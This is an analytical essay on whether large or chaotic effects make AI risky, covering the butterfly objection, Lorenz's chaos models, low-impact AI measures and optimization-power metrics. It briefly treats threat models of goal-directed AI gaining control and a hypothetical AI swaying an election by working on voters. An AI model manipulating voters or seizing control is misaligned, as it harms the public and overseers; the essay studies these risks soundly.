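# Optimization Pressure and the Difference Between Systematic and Chaotic Large Consequences

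## The argument from large impacts and the butterfly objection

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will lead to human extinction, or leave people with very little influence over the long-run future. The argument from large impacts is among the simplest of many arguments that the risk is real. Advanced AI will probably change the world a great deal, and developments that do so seem more likely than others to end in disaster.

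The butterfly objection is that nearly every act eventually changes the world a great deal. Weather is so sensitive to tiny disturbances that a butterfly's wingbeat can determine whether a storm forms weeks later on another continent, yet nobody considers butterflies a threat to civilisation. So the size of AI's effects can't by itself be a reason for alarm.

A natural reply is that, whatever the size of their effects, an AI pursuing a goal pushes events toward a narrow set of outcomes, while a butterfly pushes them in no particular direction. An observer can therefore predict the kind of outcome the AI will bring about without knowing the details. Whether this reply succeeds is harder to judge than it seems, partly because the argument it defends has changed over the years.

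### Where the argument comes from

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) collects the main arguments for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and presents each in a few short steps with some counterarguments. The ninth, large impacts, has two steps: AI development will have very large impacts relative to the scale of human society, and "large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks." It is illustrated with a photograph of replicas of Columbus's ships, captioned to the effect that events with large consequences for many aspects of life are arguably more likely to have catastrophic ones.

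"Generally" and "arguably" matter a lot here. The argument is a rule of thumb, with no account of how AI would do the harm. Much of its appeal is that a person can accept it without any view about how future AI will work.

The name "argument from large impacts" comes from Richard Ngo. Ngo (2019) wrote *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* after a 2019 conference on beneficial AI, to sort out the surprisingly varied reasons people there had for working on AI safety. He counted at least six arguments and listed them roughly from most specific to most general, with large impacts last. He argued that even someone who has little idea how artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) will turn out should expect it to have a very large impact, so research into how to direct that impact could be very valuable.

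Ngo gave the argument from large impacts a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, AGI will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution and will therefore affect the long-term future. In the strong form, AGI will make humans the second most intelligent species on the planet. Humans control the world largely because of their intelligence, so we should expect more intelligent entities to end up in control unless someone finds a reliable way to prevent it. AI Impacts treats the strong form as a separate argument, the "second species argument", which leaves only the weak form under the name "large impacts". This makes "large impacts" less useful for showing that AI is dangerous, because only the strong form identifies a particular outcome, humans losing control.

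For the weak form, Ngo referred readers to a talk that Ben Garfinkel had given in London the year before, at a conference of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money). Garfinkel had stated the argument in order to criticise it. As Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, put it, there is an intuitive "AI is a big deal" case with three premises:

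- What matters most, ethically, is the effect one has on future generations.
- Technology is likely to make the future very different from the present.
- AI stands out among the technologies likely to make especially large changes.

The conclusion is supposed to be that working on AI is a really good way to have leverage over the future.

Garfinkel found the premises plausible but denied that the conclusion follows from them. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all transformed the world, but it is very hard to imagine what an individual early in the history of any of them could have done that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. He asked his audience to picture an Englishman in 1780 who wants to make industrialisation go well for people living today. That man may not have been able to do much. Garfinkel argued that a person needs leverage, which means finding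 something that could go either way and that will then stay foreseeably good or bad far into the future. Long-term importance is perhaps necessary for leverage, but it isn't sufficient.

So neither of the two people behind the argument used it to conclude that AI will be catastrophic, or even that it probably might be. The question for both was whether AI is worth trying to influence. Ngo also wrote that he didn't necessarily endorse the arguments on his list, which sits a little awkwardly with Grace and Young's naming him as someone who has "favorably discussed" this one. (In a footnote, Young puts 80% on each person they name having endorsed the relevant argument at the time.)

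An earlier AI Impacts page, *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021), stayed close to these origins. Its argument has five steps: (1) advanced AI is likely to have a large impact relative to other developments; (2) it is therefore more likely than they are to alter humanity's long-term trajectory; (3) developments with larger impacts are more worth influencing, other things being equal; (4) it currently looks possible to influence AI; (5) AI is therefore especially likely to be worth trying to influence.

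The 2024 list replaces that page's "worth influencing" with "raises the chance of large risks", which is quite a different claim. A cheap malaria vaccine would be well worth influencing even if it had no prospect of causing a disaster, because releasing it two years earlier would save a great many lives. The 2024 version needs a further premise to get from large impacts to danger.

### Electricity and butterflies

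Grace and Young themselves list two counterarguments, and both attack the vagueness of that link.

One objection to the argument from large impacts is that "large impact" is too loose a phrase to tell whether AI has it in the relevant sense. AI is a big bundle of technologies, and any big enough bundle will have large impacts, whatever is in it. Continuing to produce electricity worldwide has an enormous impact compared with stopping, but nobody considers electricity producers an existential risk for that reason.

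On its 2021 page, AI Impacts also asks whether global agriculture surviving for another year counts as a "development", and why all of advanced AI should be treated as one development when one could pick out a single algorithmic tweak. It isn't clear whether to compare AI with a world without AI or with a world that stays much like the present one forever, and both are very unlikely. Rules of thumb about scale seem fine for dismissing trivial questions, such as which flavour of jam to buy, but they are much worse for ranking things that are all vaguely big.

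The other counterargument is the butterfly objection. Grace and Young write that, by the argument from large impacts, "perhaps we should never leave the house," since minor changes frequently have large impacts through the butterfly effect.

They don't spell the objection out, but it is a reductio. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe how lifting a finger might change the future. The movement alters the weather, the weather indirectly delays a conception by a few seconds, a genetically different person is born, and the future changes heavily. If large impacts raise the chance of large risks, lifting a finger is a large risk. It obviously isn't one, so the rule is false as stated. Staying at home doesn't help, because a person who stays at home also moves the air, and the history that follows will be just as different from the one in which they went out. Since the rule counts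 every option as equally risky, it can't help anyone choose between them.

Electricity and butterflies pose different problems for the argument from large impacts. Electricity has large effects that are quite predictable, such as lit streets and cold refrigerators, while a wingbeat's large effects on next month's weather have no predictable character. Someone who answers the butterfly objection by saying that AI's effects will be predictable in kind has distinguished AI from a wingbeat, but not yet from the power grid.

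### Outcomes, kinds and baselines

Stating the reply properly requires a way to distinguish equally large consequences by their predictability. The best published precedent has the opposite aim. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes ways to design AI systems that change the world as little as possible, by penalising a system for its impact. The butterfly effect complicates this approach. Everything that anyone does or doesn't do rearranges particles across the whole future, so a penalty on all change would penalise everything.

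Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an extremely close election. On the morning of the vote, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits. Partly because of the apricots, the voter picks Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. The effect is large, but they think it shouldn't count as high impact, since all sorts of minor things could have swung an election that close.

The *outcome space* is the set of ways things could turn out, in this case every way election day could go, down to who stood where in the queue. A *kind of outcome* is a group of detailed outcomes that count as the same for a given purpose, such as "Alice wins". The *baseline distribution* gives the probability of each outcome if the system doesn't act.

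Suppose that Alice has an even chance of winning under the baseline. The breakfast settled the result, since Bob would have won if it had been biscuits instead of apricots. But the voter is unpredictable, so a forecaster who heard about the apricots in advance would still have put Alice's chances at one half. Now suppose instead that the AI works out what sways each of several thousand undecided voters and acts on it, raising Alice's chances to nine in ten. Alice wins in this case too, and her victory matters exactly as much, but now the AI has changed the probability of a kind of outcome. Such an effect is a *systematic consequence*. An effect like that of the apricots, which changes the detailed outcome but not the probability of any kind of outcome, is a *chaotic consequence*.

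Armstrong and Levinstein offer a formula that captures this. Write X for the AI being switched on and ¬X for its staying off, and divide the possible worlds into cells, where all the worlds in a cell count as equivalent. One measure of impact, in slightly simplified notation, is the biggest gap that the AI makes in the probability of any cell A:

R = max over all A of | P(A | X) − P(A | ¬X) |

With "Alice wins" and "Bob wins" as the only cells, R is about zero for the apricots and 0.4 for the campaign of persuasion.

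Both the cells and the baseline involve some choice. Armstrong and Levinstein would define the cells using millions or billions of variables, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Naiff and Goel point out that physical size is a poor guide to which variables matter. An AI might slightly unbalance the Earth's motion, which over a billion years could shift the orbits of the planets. Measured in displaced mass, that effect would be far larger than killing every human. So outcomes have to be sorted into kinds according to what people care about.

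Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI was never turned on as the baseline. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Another candidate is the world in which the AI acts normally until now and then stops. Naiff and Goel note that for a self-driving car entering a bend, "doing nothing from now on" means a crash. The electricity example is ambiguous in the same way, because a world where the power goes off tomorrow is very different from one where nobody ever built a power station.

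### The reply in five premises

With these terms the reply to the butterfly objection looks like this.

1. Large consequences bear on risk only if they change the probability of some kind of outcome.
2. A butterfly's consequences do not.
3. A goal-directed system's consequences do, because such a system concentrates outcomes in a target set, the small group of outcomes toward which it steers.
4. AI systems are, or will be, goal-directed systems to a sufficient degree.
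5. A substantial share of the targets they might have would be bad for people.

If all five hold, then AI's large consequences raise the probability of a bad kind of outcome, and a butterfly's don't.

This argument is reconstructed from several literatures, using work that was mostly about other problems. The premise that only changed probabilities bear on risk fits the usual definitions. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites the International Organization for Standardization's definition of risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", and an event that changes no probabilities does not change that uncertainty. Park defends the premise about butterflies in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, arguing that a tornado can depend on a wingbeat, in that it would not have occurred without the wingbeat, even though the tornado is equally probable either way.

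The claim about concentration also comes from Armstrong and Levinstein. They expect the probabilities of future worlds to be spread widely over many options if there is no AI or only a low-impact one. They expect a powerful unconstrained AI to give the distribution a different shape because it would be optimising the future.

The last two premises resemble an argument that Grace and Young list separately as "competent non-aligned agents". In that argument, people build AI systems that pursue goals autonomously, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems competent enough to gain the power to achieve them. The two premises also have to distinguish AI from electricity, because a power grid easily passes the test of changing probabilities. On this reply, the difference is that AI steers toward targets and many of those targets would be bad.

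"A substantial share" in premise 5 is meaningful only relative to a baseline. Suppose the future has a one in ten chance of going badly without AI. Suppose also that AI would reliably steer the world to some target, that all possible targets are equally likely, and that one in twenty is bad. AI would then halve the risk, from 10% to 5%. Concentrating outcomes raises the risk only if bad outcomes are more common among the likely targets than in the baseline distribution.

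The reply also gives up the attraction of the argument from large impacts, which was that it required no opinion about whether AI systems would have goals. Ngo called his arguments distinct because a person can believe any one of them without believing the others, but anyone who defends this one with these five premises needs an opinion about goals and must also say what they mean by a goal. Garfinkel complained in 2018 that the case for catastrophic AI accidents often relied on "fuzzy, abstract concepts like optimization power", and AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes the same complaint about "goal-directedness", which may not mean the same thing in every argument that uses it. Until somebody defines these words and says how to measure what they refer to, "to a sufficient degree" in premise 4 has no definite meaning.

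## How a butterfly's influence works in a chaotic system

Premise 2 is that a butterfly's consequences, however large, don't change the probability of any kind of outcome. Unlike premise 4, it doesn't depend on how we define a goal, so mathematics and physics can largely settle it. Most of the relevant work began with Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### A rounded number

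In 1961, Lorenz was running a weather model with a dozen variables. To repeat a run, he typed in .506 instead of .506127, a change of about one part in 4,000. The new forecast was dramatically different from the original (Campbell, 2025, *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon*).

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, got the same behaviour out of just three equations. They describe, very roughly, a layer of fluid with a warm bottom and a cool top, in which warm fluid rises and cold fluid sinks:

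dX/dt = −10X + 10Y

dY/dt = −XZ + 28X − Y

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X measures how vigorously the fluid turns over, and its sign gives the direction. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady decline with height. The number 28 represents the strength of the heating. Nothing in the equations is random, yet in Lorenz's solution the fluid turns one way for a while with growing swings in speed, reverses, swings one or more times, reverses again, and never settles into a pattern.

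Lorenz also had a general argument that such a system must be unpredictable. Its variables stay within fixed bounds, so it eventually comes back very close to a state it has already been in. If small differences stayed small, the system would then closely follow its earlier path and more or less repeat itself forever. So in a bounded system that doesn't repeat itself, small differences must grow, which is called sensitive dependence. Lorenz concluded that nobody can forecast the weather in detail sufficiently far ahead without knowing the present weather exactly.

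Near the start of the same paper, Lorenz noted that although the details of turbulent flow are irregular, its statistics "often behave in a regular well-organized manner".

### Sequence and frequency

The butterfly arrived nine years later. Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. (The chair of the session supplied the title, according to Shen, Pielke, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Three Kinds of Butterfly Effects within Lorenz Models*.)

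Lorenz argued that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can help produce a tornado, so can all of that butterfly's other flaps, those of millions of other butterflies, and the activities of much more powerful creatures such as people. If a flap can help produce a tornado, it can equally well help prevent one. More generally, he proposed that over the years tiny disturbances "neither increase nor decrease the frequency" of tornadoes and other weather events. At most, they may change the order in which those events occur.

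This seems to be the earliest statement of premise 2, and it comes from the talk that made the butterfly famous, but Lorenz only proposed it. Most of the talk was about whether tiny disturbances grow at all. Lorenz pointed out that nobody can find out by experiment, because anyone who disturbs the atmosphere will never know what it would have done otherwise. He used pairs of computer simulations with slightly different starting points. Errors in the broad weather pattern doubled in about three days, and errors in the positions of individual clouds doubled in hours or less. He thought, with less confidence, that the small errors would cause errors in the broad pattern after a day or so. He also thought that some quantities, such as a week's total rainfall, might be predictable further ahead than the pattern as a whole.

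None of this directly shows how often tornadoes occur. Lorenz said little about that, beyond remarking that if a butterfly's flap can help cause a tornado, it can "equally well" help prevent one. It helps to look at a system simple enough to solve completely.

### Storms in a one-line system

In his 1963 paper, Lorenz noticed that the highest value of Z in each swing almost exactly determines the highest value in the next. He idealised this as a rule for a number M between 0 and 1: if M is below a half, double it, and if it is above a half, replace it with 2 − 2M. If two starting values differ by ε, they differ by 2ε after one step, 4ε after two and 2ᵏε after k, until the gap is about as wide as the range allows.

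Writing x for sin²(πM/2) turns this rule into

x' = 4x(1 − x)

where x' is the next value of x. Mathematicians call this the logistic map. Suppose that x describes each day's weather in some imaginary place, and that a day with x above 0.9 is a storm. Starting from 0.3, the next five days are roughly 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02 and 0.09, so a storm comes on the third day. Short-range forecasting is easy here. A storm follows any day on which x is between about 0.34 and 0.66, and storms never come two days running.

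Long-range forecasting is another matter. The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, is the average rate at which a tiny gap between two trajectories grows. For a rule with one variable it is

λ = the long-run average of ln |s|

where s is the slope of the rule at each point the trajectory visits. After n steps, a tiny gap of size ε has grown to about ε·e^(λn). A positive exponent therefore means sensitive dependence. The slope of this map is 4 − 8x, so a gap shrinks when x is close to a half and nearly quadruples when x is close to 0 or 1. The average of ln |s| works out at ln 2, or about 0.69, which means that gaps double per step on average, as they do in Lorenz's version.

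Suppose two trajectories start 10⁻¹⁵ apart. Fifty daily doublings multiply that gap by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, so after about 50 days knowing one trajectory no longer helps predict the other. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days.

The number of storms, on the other hand, hardly changes. In Lorenz's version M spends equal time in equal parts of its range, because each small interval receives its points from two intervals half as long. Converting M to x crowds the values toward the two ends and gives x the density 1/(π√(x(1 − x))). The area under this curve above 0.9 is

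1 − (2/π) arcsin √0.9 ≈ 0.205

so each of the two trajectories has a storm on about 20.5% of days in the long run. Once they have separated, there is a storm in one and not in the other on about a third of all days (2 × 0.205 × 0.795 ≈ 0.33). The nudge has completely changed when the storms come, and has left their frequency alone.

Some trajectories are exceptions. One that starts at exactly 0.75 stays there forever and never has a storm, but the slightest nudge would give it storms on a fifth of its days. Lorenz found that his rule has infinitely many repeating sequences, but that they are so rare that a starting value picked at random has no chance of belonging to one.

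### Two histories and two distributions

The example depends on long-run frequencies, but there is a more general reason why the nudge makes so little difference to a forecaster.

Suppose that a forecaster knows today's x only to within an interval of width 10⁻¹⁰, and considers every value in it equally likely. A nudge of 10⁻¹⁵ slides this interval along by a hundred-thousandth of its width. The old interval and the new one coincide except for a sliver at each end, and each sliver holds a hundred-thousandth of the probability. Since the starting value determines everything that happens later, the nudge can only change the forecast through those slivers. So for any event A at all, whether it is a storm in 60 days or a stormless year,

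| P(A | nudge) − P(A | no nudge) | ≤ size of nudge / width of uncertainty = 10⁻⁵

The left-hand side is the gap that Armstrong and Levinstein maximise to get R, their measure of impact. Chaos can greatly increase the distance between two points, but it can never widen this gap between two distributions. In the storm example, chaos soon almost closes the gap. After about 35 days the forecaster's interval has spread over the whole range of x, and before long the chance of a storm on any given day is close to 20.5% with or without the nudge.

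So a chaotic consequence greatly changes what actually happens but barely changes the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The definition in the previous section, under which the probabilities don't change at all, is slightly too strong.

The ratio also shows when the idea stops applying. If the forecaster knew x to within 10⁻¹⁶, the nudge would be ten times their uncertainty. A storm seven weeks away might then go from nearly certain to nearly impossible. Whether a consequence is chaotic therefore depends on both the system and how much the observer knows. A person with enough knowledge could even choose the nudge to cause or prevent the storm.

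### A system with two stable regimes

Lorenz's claim about frequencies holds for the logistic map partly because almost every trajectory has the same long-run behaviour. Some systems have two possible long-run behaviours, and a small change near the boundary between them can determine which one occurs.

In Lorenz's convection equations, a tiny disturbance can change how often an event occurs in the long run if the strength of the heating is lowered from 28 to 10. The fluid then settles into a steady rotation in one direction or the other, and a small disturbance can no longer reverse it. But a motionless fluid is unstable, so the tiniest push decides which way it will turn from then on. If clockwise rotation counts as a storm, that push determines whether there is a storm every day or never.

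The claim about probabilities still holds, because the argument from the two slivers never assumed that the system was chaotic or had only one long-run behaviour. If a forecaster can't tell which way the fluid is already drifting, and the nudge is tiny compared with that uncertainty, they should put the chance of clockwise rotation at about a half whether or not the nudge occurs. The nudge settles the direction the way the apricots settled the close election. But if someone had brought the fluid so nearly to rest that the nudge was larger than any remaining motion, a nudge in a known direction would make one outcome nearly certain. That would be a systematic consequence, however small the nudge. So premise 2 should be about probabilities, and the frequency of storms over the years is good evidence for those only if the system can't get stuck in one regime.

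Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, describes adding continual random noise to Lorenz's 1963 equations, with the heating back at its original strength. The noise stabilises the two regimes, although one might expect it to make the fluid switch direction more erratically. Palmer explains that the switches take place only in small regions of the space of possible states, where a little noise can disrupt them.

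This noise changes how the system typically behaves, even though it isn't aimed at anything. A single nudge moves the system onto another trajectory under the same rules, whereas permanent noise changes the rules. Lorenz's talk doesn't fully distinguish the two when it goes from one flap to "minuscule disturbances" in general. The frequency of tornadoes could differ in a world without insects, even if no single butterfly affects it.

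### A history that happens once

Another difficulty with human history is that it happens only once, so we can't rerun the twentieth century thousands of times and count how often great wars occur. The probability of a great war therefore has to be an observer's probability, meaning how strongly someone with particular information should expect one.

In this sense, premise 2 seems right about history too. If someone lifts a finger, as in Naiff and Goel's example, every head of government a century later might be someone who would otherwise not have existed. But a person in 1900 who heard that somebody had just lifted a finger would have no reason to think a great war more or less likely.

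One problem with this approach is that the same consequence can be systematic for one observer and chaotic for another, because they know different things. If the capricious voter in the apricot example had a wife who knew exactly what apricots do to his mood, she could tell at breakfast that Alice's chances had improved. The consequence would be systematic for her and chaotic for every pollster in the country. A second problem is that probabilities are much harder to check here than in the case of the map, where anybody can run the rule for a million steps and count the storms. The first problem does little damage to an argument about risk, because the probabilities that matter there are those available to the people deciding what to do. (Whether the effects they can't foresee also cancel out morally is a separate question.) The second problem is more serious, and it applies to any forecast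 of an unprecedented event.

### Do real wingbeats matter?

The explanation so far assumes that a wingbeat can have large effects on the weather. Meteorologists disagree about whether it can, and even about what Lorenz meant.

Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue that Lorenz meant something stronger by the butterfly effect than sensitive dependence. In his 1963 model, a sufficiently accurate measurement allows a forecast as far ahead as desired. But in a 1969 paper on flows with many scales of motion, he proposed that some fluids have a fixed forecast horizon, which no improvement in measurement short of perfection can extend. The horizon is fixed because errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones.

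Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that gives good forecasts for seven days. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the size of the boxes brings smaller eddies into view. If errors in those eddies grow twice as fast, the improvement buys only three and a half more days. The next halving buys half as much again, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days

Lorenz wrote in 1969 that, by the horizon, two almost identical states will differ "as greatly as randomly chosen states of the system". This fits premise 2 well. Beyond the horizon, a forecaster can use only the general distribution of weather, which is the same with or without the flap.

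We don't know whether the real atmosphere has such a horizon. Nobody has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, imply one. Palmer, Döring and Seregin think the evidence supports one for disturbances that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the scale at which viscosity smooths out motion. Even then the effect is intermittent. Real butterflies are so near the lower end of that size range that it is somewhat doubtful whether the effect applies to them.

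Shen and colleagues are more sceptical. They regard sensitive dependence as well established and the 1969 horizon as an open question, and they think the idea that a flap could create an organised storm far away is best treated as a metaphor. They object that the 1969 model is linear and prone to numerical instability, which may account for part of its limited predictability. The horizon also depends on how the fluid's energy is divided between large and small eddies. It is about 2.7 times the turnover time of the largest eddies under one standard division, but becomes infinite under a steeper one, in which the small eddies have less of the energy. Shen and colleagues report that Lorenz said in 2008 that he was still "unsure of the proper answer" to the question in his title.

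Three of these sceptics, Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), later wrote in a letter to *Physics Today* that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas. In the excerpts Pielke quotes in *Can a Butterfly in Brazil Really Cause a Tornado in Texas?*, they reason that a flap stirs the air on a scale of about 10 millimetres, and that at that scale and below, friction turns motion into heat before the disturbance can grow. A thunderstorm in Brazil, by contrast, can affect the weather a long way off.

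Palmer replied in the same issue that their model was plausible but heuristic, and that no rigorous proof exists either way. He cited *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev, Eyink and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that large circulations may be sensitive even to the motions of individual molecules.

The two sides seem to be talking partly about different things. Pielke and his co-authors have a good case that a flap can't grow into a tornado by creating a disturbance that gets bigger as it travels. Their argument is weaker against the possibility that a flap could make the difference between a tornado and no tornado by leaving the air slightly different, because the air is still slightly different after the flap has turned into heat. This may not matter much for practical forecasting, because Durran and Gingrich (2014)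 found that errors in the large-scale pattern, which would be there without any butterflies, may often limit forecasts of winter storms.

Which of them is right doesn't matter much for premise 2 either. If Pielke and his co-authors are right, butterflies have no large consequences, and the premise is trivially true. The butterfly objection would then need a different example, but a thunderstorm would do, or a person who delays a stranger by a few seconds. If Palmer is right, wingbeats may well determine which tornadoes occur, but a forecaster who learns of one particular flap still has no reason to expect more tornadoes.

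## What optimization is and how it is measured

Premise 3 is that a goal-directed system, unlike a butterfly, concentrates outcomes in a small target set. To judge this premise, we need to know what makes a system goal-directed and, preferably, how to measure how strongly it concentrates outcomes. The answers proposed since the 1940s mostly agree about torpedoes but disagree about trees, bottle caps and lottery winners, and some count nearly everything as an optimizer.

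### Correction toward a goal

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short paper that helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed toward a final condition, such as contact with another object. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, because its movement is orderly but not directed toward a final condition. A gun doesn't meet it either, because although people use guns for many purposes, a gun will fire just as well in a random direction.

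They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague. Their more precise idea is negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. Suppose that at each step a machine corrects a fraction c of its remaining error e. The error then becomes

e' = (1 − c)e

If c is a half, the error halves at each step. Ten steps then shrink any gap between two machines about a thousandfold, so machines that start a kilometre apart end up within a metre of each other. In the logistic map, which has sensitive dependence, ten steps instead widen a tiny gap about a thousandfold. Feedback fails if c is greater than 2, because the machine overshoots by more than it was originally off and its swings keep growing. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing further and further as they bring a glass of water to their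 mouths.

Rosenblueth and colleagues class a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is too fast for the snake to correct on the way. Yet they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signal from the goal is needed at some time. Probably the best way to reconcile these claims is to note that the snake had to see the frog before it struck. On this reading, information about the target must shape the action but need not keep arriving once the action has begun.

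The paper ranks purposeful behaviour only by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs toward where the mouse will be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target must predict two paths, the target's and the stone's, and Rosenblueth and his co-authors suggest that people may be capable of higher orders of prediction than other mammals. This ranking would presumably put a grandmaster above a thermostat, but it doesn't measure how small a target either one hits.

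### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a measure. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with an ordering of the possible outcomes from most to least preferred, and asks what share of them are at least as good as the one that actually came about. The smaller the share, the smaller the target that the system hit. For an outcome x,

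optimization power of x = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as x)

The best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 3 bits, since only one outcome in eight is that good. The second best scores 2 bits, since two in eight are at least that good, and the worst scores 0. Each further bit halves the size of the target. Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, quotes the standard example of a one-in-a-million solution, which comes to log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9 bits. (This is Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the low-impact proposal in the first section.)

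When outcomes aren't equally likely, it is natural to weight them by the baseline distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) does this, so a score of 2 bits means there was a one in four chance of doing at least this well by default. It also scores an action by averaging the scores of the outcomes it might lead to.

Scoring only the outcome doesn't distinguish systematic consequences from chaotic ones, as the election between Alice and Bob shows. Suppose "Alice wins" ranks above "Bob wins", and each has an even chance under the baseline. If Alice wins, the outcome scores 1 bit, whether the cause was a breakfast of apricots or a campaign that swayed thousands of voters. But the campaign gave Alice a nine in ten chance of winning, so as an action it scores 0.9 bits, while eating the apricots scores 0.5, the same as doing nothing.

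### What luck scores

Suppose that nothing at all is steering, so that the outcome is simply a random draw from the baseline. If the outcomes vary continuously, the share that are at least as good as the one drawn is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. It follows that

P(k bits or more) = 2⁻ᵏ

and the average score is

∫₀¹ −log₂ u du = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits

(With eight equally likely outcomes the average is slightly lower, about 1.09 bits.)

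A score of 5 bits turns up by luck once in 32 tries. If a million people each take one chance, one of them will probably score around 20 bits. A single high score therefore proves little, especially if somebody picked it out because it was high. Repeated high scores are much better evidence. Ten independent scores would average 5 bits or more by luck only about once in four million times.

A wingbeat scores no higher on average than chance. As the previous section showed, a flap that is tiny compared with a forecaster's uncertainty leaves the forecaster's probabilities almost unchanged, so the weather that follows is in effect a random draw from the baseline. Under any ranking of next month's weather fixed in advance, the average score is about 1.44 bits with or without the flap.

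Even a result that luck would rarely produce isn't always evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described a case where any optimizer would be sure to reach at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, although luck does that well only one time in 1,024. The evidence depends on how probable the result is with an optimizer compared with how probable it is without one, and Yudkowsky's measure gives only the probability without one.

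### Targets chosen afterwards

Outcomes have to be ranked beforehand because any result can be called the target afterwards. Thirty coin flips produce one of about a billion possible strings, and someone can always claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that string, which would make it a 30-bit achievement. The same reasoning would make a butterfly a very powerful optimizer for whichever tornado happens to occur. *Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, lists such trivial targets among the cases that a good definition has to exclude, and notes that an optimizing system still has no generally accepted formal definition.

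Yudkowsky raises the coin example himself and answers it with a compression test. Describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the total description of what happens. For a typical string of thirty flips, specifying the supposed target takes about thirty bits, as many as the string itself, so mentioning a mind doesn't shorten the description. The target also doesn't help predict the next thirty flips. Likewise, saying that a butterfly wanted a tornado doesn't help predict what its next flap will do.

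This isn't quite enough, since "the coin wants to land heads" does compress a run of thirty heads. Yudkowsky adds that there mustn't be a better description that avoids talk of optimization, and here there is one: the coin always lands heads. On his view, talk of optimization is worth having when we can disturb a system so that its intermediate steps become hard to predict in detail, while its final outcome remains easy to predict. (A later section takes up that kind of prediction.)

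This makes optimization depend partly on the observer. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict people as we predict clockwork, without needing to think of them as wanting anything. He seems right about when the concept is useful, but it would be odd if a chess program stopped optimizing as soon as somebody understood its code, since it would still beat human opponents.

### Compared with what?

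The score also depends on the baseline. A win at chess is worth many bits compared with random legal moves, and perhaps 1 or 2 bits compared with the moves of an equally strong player. Yudkowsky thinks people's intuitive baseline includes a fair amount of human intelligence, so solutions that are obvious to a person don't seem improbable. He suggests this is one reason people say there has been no progress in AI.

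*Meaning & Agency* (2023), an essay that a commenter quotes under *Optimisation Measures* (2023), raises a deeper problem. An observer who knows that a competent optimizer is present already expects a good result. To get a baseline, the observer has to forget about the optimizer while keeping their other beliefs fixed, and it isn't clear how to do this in general. An algorithm for it might need a way to detect agency, which is what the measure was supposed to help with. The essay concludes that the measure works better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

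I think this objection is sound, but it only slightly weakens the argument about AI risk, because there we usually know which machine we are asking about.

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. Using it requires guessing what would have happened in that world, but it doesn't require a way to detect agency.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to Yudkowsky that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. A billionaire who wants a private island scores very well. Yudkowsky answered that by intelligence he meant efficient optimization across many domains, not the number of bits scored in any one. A related complaint, from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, is that the score may reflect the surroundings more than the person, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert.

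In an argument about risk, it's fine that wealth can raise an actor's optimization score, because an actor who can reliably bring about unlikely outcomes is equally consequential whether they use intelligence or money. But the source of a score matters for predicting the next one, because luck doesn't repeat, money lasts only until someone spends it, and skill at one task may not carry over to another.

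### How much better?

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of outcomes, so it doesn't capture how much better one outcome is than another. He imagines a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it correctly takes 1 bit, the same as calling a coin toss correctly.

Armstrong was bothered by the opposite case, where an AI finds a solution ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Such an AI, he wrote, "is not one to fear." Commenters replied that the small gain is a property of the problem. If every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99, then one bit gets you to 0.99 and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. This is a reasonable defence of the measure, but it means that you can't tell how large a danger is from the number of bits.

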